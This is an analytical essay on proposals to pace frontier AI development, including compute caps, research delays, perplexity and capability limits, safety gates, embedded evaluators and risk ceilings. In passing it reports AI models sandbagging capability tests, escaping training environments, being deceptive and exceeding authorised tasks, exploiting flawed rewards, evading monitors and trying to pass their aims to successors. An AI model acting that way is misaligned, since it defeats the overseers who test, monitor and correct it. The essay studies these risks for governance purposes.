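Compute may not keep doubling at a steady rate. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the research group Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time it needs to expand, so later doublings would take longer and a fixed share would last longer. But a company can also change how it divides its research compute. If final training runs take 10% of it, a company whose research compute falls tenfold could still train a model as large as before by giving up all its experiments. It would learn little and could not do this often, but one large run might be enough to cross a dangerous threshold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends a cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as companies approach the cap, and a separate limit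 on individual runs as a backstop.

AI Futures would adjust the shares based on what the models can do. Auditors would test released and internal models and combine the results into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on many benchmarks. If capability rose too quickly, the government would tighten the shares. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, to reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research records. Even if companies didn't cheat, the tests would only measure progress that had already happened.

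### Ways around the limits

Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. A developer could move research outside the company and record it as customer service. For example, it could sell inference to a friendly company that uses it to generate practice tasks and graded answers, and then buy the resulting data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures would make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Larsen and Dean are more permissive about customer data, but they would count any inference that feeds back into training as capabilities compute.

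In December 2026 a California senator introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier research from April 2027, at a percentage it does not yet specify. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*, but warn that startups could use the big developers' models for AI research without using up the developers' allowances, and that the results might then reach those developers. Rules to prevent this deal with data better than with ideas, because a ban on buying data would not stop a developer from hiring the people who had the idea.

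A company could also do forbidden work on chips that auditors do not know about. Lifland, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), points out that this would defeat almost any pacing rule, including limits on training runs and requirements for safeguards. His group now wants companies to begin by regularly publishing how they use all their compute, with independent auditors to verify the reports. The website for Larsen and Dean's proposal suggests a report every two weeks. The authors are most concerned about outside compute and misclassified research, because companies could get both wrong without anyone deliberately lying. They estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, and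 one that reported 5% might be using 11%, more than twice what it reported, so very low limits would be hard to enforce.

Safety research that also improves capability is harder to deal with, because the people doing it may sincerely be trying to improve safety. Pachocki says that concrete progress on alignment has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was essential to the first AI assistants. Another is chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only once models could reason at length. Publishing such discoveries removes the company's private advantage, but it also lets everyone else use them, including foreign companies. AI Futures therefore favours the United States publishing all its AI research only under an international agreement.

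By November, Larsen and Dean had chosen a stricter approach and would classify research after all. People and AI systems would sort the jobs, counting anything with a positive effect on capability as capabilities research even if it also helps safety. A company could no longer exceed its limit by calling a project safety work. But this rule would discourage the research Pachocki considers most fruitful, because a project like reinforcement learning from human feedback would have to compete for the small capabilities allowance. A government would have to choose between the August version, which protects mixed research better, and the November version, which does more to slow capabilities.

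Some research needs very little compute, and people can still develop new ideas under any limit on chips. How much a compute limit slows research depends on how strongly research output rises with compute. Suppose output is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*. A tenfold cut in compute then makes research ten times slower if *a* is 1, about 3.2 times slower if *a* is 0.5, and only about 1.6 times slower if *a* is 0.2.

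Pachocki's experience suggests a high value. He writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute, and that most new algorithms are discovered on the way to larger scale. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. They checked part of the theory on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In both, time horizon rose with training compute in the same roughly linear way on logarithmic scales. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it does not show that researchers need large amounts of compute to invent better methods.

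Supporters have another reply if AI agents do the research. The agents need chips to run, and Larsen and Dean count that inference as capabilities compute, so a cap would limit the number of agents as well as the experiments they can run. This reply fails if small models are exempt. SB 27 covers only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues fear that companies could escape the cap by doing their research with smaller models. They think algorithms already improve so fast that a new model below the threshold can outperform a larger one several months older, so they would remove or revise the exemption.

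None of the supporters expects a compute limit to be enough alone. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. AI Futures likes compute shares partly because they are hard to abuse. They apply equally to every frontier company, so an official has little room to punish a disfavoured one, and a bribe to overlook a violation would be easier to expose than a biased judgement about risk. But a constant percentage cap provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment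 and governance.

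## Limits on how fast or how far capabilities may rise

A compute cap limits one input to AI research, but companies can get more out of the same compute as their methods improve. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their main frontier AI laws. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments. Some proposals therefore limit capabilities directly, either for AI that does AI research or for any model.

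### A nine-month wait before models can do AI research

The third option in the AI Futures Project's August paper would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. With a nine-month delay, Anthropic's researchers in early December 2026 could not have used any model for this work that finished training after early March. That would have ruled out Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and the stronger models it keeps for internal use. Anthropic could still have trained and sold new models.

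The rule targets the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. If a company cannot start on a new generation until it can use the previous one for research, a nine-month wait adds nine months to every generation, however quickly the company works.

| Time per generation at full speed | Time with a nine-month wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 months | 1.75 times |
| 6 months | 15 months | 2.5 times |
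| 3 months | 12 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 10 months | 10 times |

This is an extreme case, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. But the pattern agrees with AI Futures' own modelling, in which this rule allows faster progress than the compute shares do while models are weak, and slower progress once they are strong. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only a little.

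The wait would also give people nine months to examine a model before it could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them, which is usually the reverse of what happens now.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures thinks they could learn this with practice. Some cases would be hard, such as an engineer using the newest model to repair software that serves both customers and training runs. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. Without the exceptions, safety researchers would have to work with assistants at least nine months old. A possible compromise is to allow newer models only in safety research that the company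 publishes. Regulators would also need to define when training ends, because developers often keep adjusting a model after release.

A delay of this kind creates its own overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company would accumulate strong models it was not yet allowed to use for research. If the rule collapsed, the company could start using all of them at once.

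The government could instead set a ceiling on the measured capability of models used for research, or ban AI from the research altogether. AI Futures considers a ceiling more complicated than a waiting period. It thinks one country could keep a ceiling fixed indefinitely only if it were set fairly high. A waiting period avoids this problem because the permitted models improve over time. Auditors also need only a date to apply it.

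### Amodei's speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five principles for AI legislation, one of which is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He lists this separately from pacing the frontier in general, and alongside requirements for risk assessment, auditing and outside evaluators. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as the point when AI systems can entirely build their own successors. Humans might then be more likely to lose control, because any flaw in how they secure, monitor or train the systems would matter much more.

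A limit on full self-improvement would still allow a lot of AI assistance. Anthropic's engineers already ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic's models are not necessarily improving eight times as fast. Still, the increase illustrates why a speed limit must define how much of the work AI may do. Kaplan suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research and how much people remain involved in it.

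机器之心 reports that Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period. A company would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, and would test it in the meantime. This resembles the AI Futures rule on a much smaller scale. A ten-day wait (an arbitrary figure) would leave enough time for some tests. It would add about 5% to a six-month model generation, which hardly slows development, but a third to a one-month generation.

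Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and protecting its models from theft. Lifland's group would expect this to delay capabilities by only a few days if other research continues, so its value depends mostly on how Anthropic uses the time and whether other companies follow.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a limit on how capable AI may become compared with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit superintelligence. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

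They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so their case for a limit does not depend on alignment failing (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

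Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not yet specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and say OpenAI suffered a real competitive disadvantage in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment.

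A limit defined relative to human ability also needs a scale for comparing people with AI. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which they call OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ. The comparison with IQ is loose, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts a particular set of texts.

### What perplexity measures

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model sees a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The developer then adjusts the model so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. To calculate perplexity, an evaluator runs the model on text it has not seen in training and applies this formula:

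perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. The part inside the brackets is the loss, also called log-perplexity, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A model with a loss of 2.0 nats has a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4, so its uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.9, perplexity falls to about 6.7. No model can reach a loss of 0, which is a perplexity of 1, on ordinary text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

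In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the many methods used to build modern AI mostly draw on the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He proposes that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

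Perplexity is a practical measure for a capability limit because it condenses broad ability into one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an ordinary test. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Because the limit would apply to the trained model, a company that found a more efficient training method would reach it sooner, whereas under a compute cap the company could use that method to train a stronger model.

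Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on this scale. That makes it hard to choose a limit by perplexity alone, although a government that wanted to slow development immediately could set the limit at the current level.

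Comparisons between companies are difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 nats on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much better even though it predicts the passage no better. Evaluators can correct this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. They also need to test every model on the same text, whereas OpenAI's published figures come from a small sample of its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could produce a shared dataset fairly easily.

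### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The main alternative is to test finished models on tasks, but a single test soon stops being useful. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

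The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with a statistical method called item response theory. The method estimates an ability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. In its basic form, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50%, and one with an ability of 160 would score 73%. Models with abilities of 190 and 200 would score about 98% and 99%, so telling them apart reliably would take a harder benchmark. Because many models have taken both easy and hard tests, the method can place all the tests on one scale and estimate a model's ability even if the model has taken only some of them.

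Epoch AI scales its capabilities index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It estimated GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at 152.0, with an uncertainty range of 149.0 to 157.0. Those eight points equal about half a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 16.6 points a year. An annual speed limit based on the index would need a wide margin, or regulators would sometimes punish a company for measurement error.

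According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has its own version of the index that adds internal benchmarks to public ones, first used in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic can use this version to score models that outsiders cannot test. But outsiders then have to trust the company's benchmarks and results unless an evaluator inside the company can check them.

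### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own model losses. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The figures and details of his argument below come from 机器之心's account.

Loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index.

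| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length. Both are far more capable than GPT-4o but have almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

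Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game a loss limit. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train partly on an objective other than predicting the next token. This would raise the measured loss, but the model could be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, so nothing would discourage this. By contrast, a company that wanted a worse index score would have to make its product worse or misreport the results, and auditors have a better chance of catching misreporting.

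Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this, but subtler methods might be hard to distinguish from genuine research decisions. To detect them, auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model further to check for hidden ability, as in capability tests.

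The most serious safety objection to a cap on pretraining is that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder on tasks. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if the reward in one has a flaw, intense training can teach a model to exploit it. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also thinks stronger pretrained models generalise better from alignment training.

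Kaplan's evidence is a comparison of four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. On an automated audit where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining scored lower. Kaplan calls this preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The four models also differ in overall ability. A better comparison would use two equally capable models, one with stronger pretraining and the other with more reinforcement learning.

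Pachocki's worry about monitoring supports the opposite conclusion. OpenAI has found that models get better at working without written reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan accepts this finding and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but he argues that better pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors. Neither company has shown that its preferred route is safer at the same level of capability, so limiting only one kind of training could move research towards the more dangerous one.

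### How much a perplexity cap would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well the pretrained model behind each one predicts text (its perplexity). He then predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch index from this perplexity and the release date. With perplexity held constant, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

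If the result carries over to the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. The companies in his sample were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably speed up reinforcement learning by moving people and chips to it. But reinforcement learning might yield smaller and smaller gains without better pretrained models.

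Larsen and colleagues suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough that further reinforcement learning alone might turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then find ways to build still smarter AI under the cap. They also worry about a buildup of unused pretraining methods, which rivals could steal, and would limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

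Even so, they support a cap run by an independent third party, because it would allow some more time and establish a standard that companies could improve. Kaplan's preferred system would keep loss as an early warning. It would add index scores for finished models, along with tests of how well models can evade monitoring. This covers more of the risk, but companies would have to agree what to do when the measures give conflicting results.

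### Whether progress has accelerated

A speed limit requires a way to measure how fast AI is improving, and the available measures disagree. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic has since reported a steeper trend in its own models' scores, but as of August 2026 the Epoch index showed no recent speed-up across the industry.

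A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of notes by a pseudonymous writer on AI, offers a way to reconcile these results. The 2024 acceleration in the industry's best scores came mainly from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, after which it caught up and took the lead. The industry's best scores therefore did not accelerate twice and are not improving at four times the original rate. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

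Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to the coding agents that now help its researchers. If they are right, the speed-up could compound, and a nine-month wait would slow it considerably. If the cause was a one-time improvement in training, the rate may settle down, and the wait would have less effect.

OpenAI's pretraining losses suggest a far bigger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The models' scores on the Epoch index did not accelerate nearly as much.

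Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had made little progress in pretraining before GPT-5.3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Ord notes that the test text is code, which newer models train on more heavily. Ivanov got much the same results with code, web pages and other text, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out for OpenAI's models.

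In Anthropic's newest figures, the unreleased models improve faster than the released ones.

| Claude model | Month in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
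| Unreleased model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4, 6.9 points behind the unreleased November model. From Fable 5 to Opus 5.5, the index score rose 7.5 points in about three months, a rate of 30 points a year. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points in about three months, a rate of 42 points a year. Three models over three months cannot establish a trend, and Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch's. Still, a limit of 20 points a year would allow the industry's rate of 16.6, while Anthropic's released and unreleased models would both clearly exceed the limit.

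The same uncertainty affects Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI's November model needs to improve by 0.032 to reach the start of the range where he expects transformative capabilities, and by 0.052 to reach the end. That would take 2.5 to 4 months at the rate since February 2026, or about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the earlier rate.

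## Safety conditions that must be met before development continues

A safety gate lets a company develop AI as fast as it likes, provided its safeguards match its models' capabilities. The rule specifies a dangerous capability, the safeguard a developer must have before going further, and the work that must stop until then. For example, once a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer might have to stop training stronger models until its security could keep a criminal group from stealing the model's parameters.

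How long a company waits depends on how well it has prepared. If its models reach the threshold in March and the required security will be ready in September, it waits six months. If it finished the security in February, it does not wait. A gate therefore rewards early work on safeguards, which a speed limit does not. But a gate also gives the company a reason to conclude that its model is still below the threshold, or that a weak safeguard is good enough.

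A gate can apply to training, to a company's internal use of a model, or to its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a gate on release alone would not have stopped them.

### Voluntary gates

Researchers call promises of this kind if-then commitments. Anthropic made an early one in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, argued in early 2025 that people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who think it is decades away can accept the same commitment, because it requires nothing until a model reaches the threshold.

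Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They note that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. A company's framework can therefore gain some legal force, although the company still chooses most of its contents.

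Open Philanthropy doubted that capability tests were good enough for this role, because many could rule out a danger but not confirm one. A model that failed an easy biology test probably could not help anyone build a weapon, but passing did not show that it could. Once models pass all the easy tests, a company needs much harder ones to find out whether its model has crossed the threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It said that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited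 the February change. The statement also accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because a company that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But every company in a race can give the same reason, and if they all accept it, none will keep a voluntary safety condition once it becomes a serious disadvantage. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is much weaker than the old one because it doesn't specify a test result that would make the company stop.

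### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has stopped work several times without a competitor doing the same. It delayed training runs after the July attack and paused training again in September after another escape. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), repeated the company's promise to slow down when safeguards fall behind. Lehane also described a requirement that its Astra model go through an alignment evaluation before more employees could work with it.

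Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

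This is good evidence that a voluntary gate can stop a product close to release, even at a company facing heavy competition. It is weaker evidence about the gates that matter most for pacing. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself, and the next release followed soon after. The training pauses were reactions to incidents, whereas a gate is supposed to stop work before an incident happens.

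Anthropic has slowed down too, despite dropping its promise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents. Anthropic is also delaying its next model's training from November to January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic has also adopted the cooling-off period he suggested, setting it at 14 days. Either company could reverse any of these choices next month.

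### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot tell from a published report whether a company applied its own rules honestly, so Amodei put embedded evaluators first in his September plan. They would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, where they work alongside the staff.

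On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR was starting to receive employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is also evaluating Anthropic's models.

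The six members of the METR team have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

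Three weeks later METR published its view of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern for a company that wants to slow the race, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for pacing. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

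OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge because each assessor gets only the access its project needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

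The comparison with banks makes both arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that govern accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

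Funding is another problem, because Anthropic is paying Accenture even though, under its own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also concedes that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Access is still a large improvement, because an evaluator who can question engineers and read training records is much harder to mislead than one who receives only a finished model. But access does not give evaluators any power to stop a training run.

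### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes giving that power to the government. Under his first principle, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.

Amodei's second principle is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, its internal use or further training. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials could not make them secretly or arbitrarily. The third principle would require every frontier company to admit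 embedded evaluators.

These principles go further than the framework Anthropic proposed in June. According to The Decoder, that framework would require a risk report at least every six months, disclosure of serious security incidents within 15 days, and at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company. Anthropic released three important models between June and September, so a single six-month report could cover them all. An assessment at the start of each training run would come early enough to change what the company does.

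It would also have to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. A company could handle the uncertainty by testing the model at intervals during training and stopping if it was more capable than expected. This is one reason the government would need power over training and internal use as well as release.

In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that states should be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm it caused through carelessness even if it complied with the federal rules. This reduces the danger that companies could use compliance with weak safety conditions as a legal defense. However, liability does little about the worst outcomes, since a company could not pay for a global catastrophe and the courts might not survive one.

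### Thresholds for dangerous research

Amodei's gates apply to models, but in August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed applying them to research activities. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff into wider use of existing AI, through inference and new applications, or into research that makes further automation safer. IFP includes work on society's defences in this safety research.

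IFP leaves the choice of threshold to later analysis, but one example would be the point at which AI agents design and run most of a company's experiments without human review. A company that crossed it might lend half its research chips to a biology project and use the other half to build better monitoring. It could still improve its models in other ways. IFP stresses that AI might advance much faster than it does today under such a system, as long as jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos did not happen every day.

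Like the nine-month wait, this might be acceptable to people who doubt that AI will ever automate research, since they should expect that companies will never reach the higher thresholds. A compute cap, by contrast, slows development whether or not they are right.

Choosing the thresholds in time is difficult. IFP cites estimates from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate their research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast that it will do over 99% of research tasks by 2032. But IFP says that researchers still understand little about automated AI research or its risks, and it asks whether a threshold should depend on the speed of the research or the kind of capability it pursues. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, write the guidelines, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. Incentives may also be too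 weak, because a company that expects to win the race through automated research would need a very large subsidy, or a penalty, to give that research up.

### A legal ceiling on risk

The fourth option in the AI Futures Project's August paper would regulate risk directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors with the same access as employees at each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and could forbid any company from exceeding a set level of risk.

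The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best of its four options if the government could run it well. Unlike a compute share, it would let a company choose the cheapest way to become safer. A company that caught a model trying to pass its aims to its successor could withdraw that model and keep working with others. It might also pay for heavier monitoring, or use a less efficient training method that keeps a model's reasoning readable. A company with strong evidence of safety could move quickly.

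The group gives a 1% existential risk per month as an example of a ceiling. Because the risk compounds, a company that ran exactly this risk every month would have an 11.4% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year (1 − 0.99^12). The group assumes three frontier companies, and its figures make most sense if the 1% ceiling applies to each company separately.

| Period | One company at 1% a month | Three companies at 1% a month each |
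|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 5 years | 45.3% | 83.6% |

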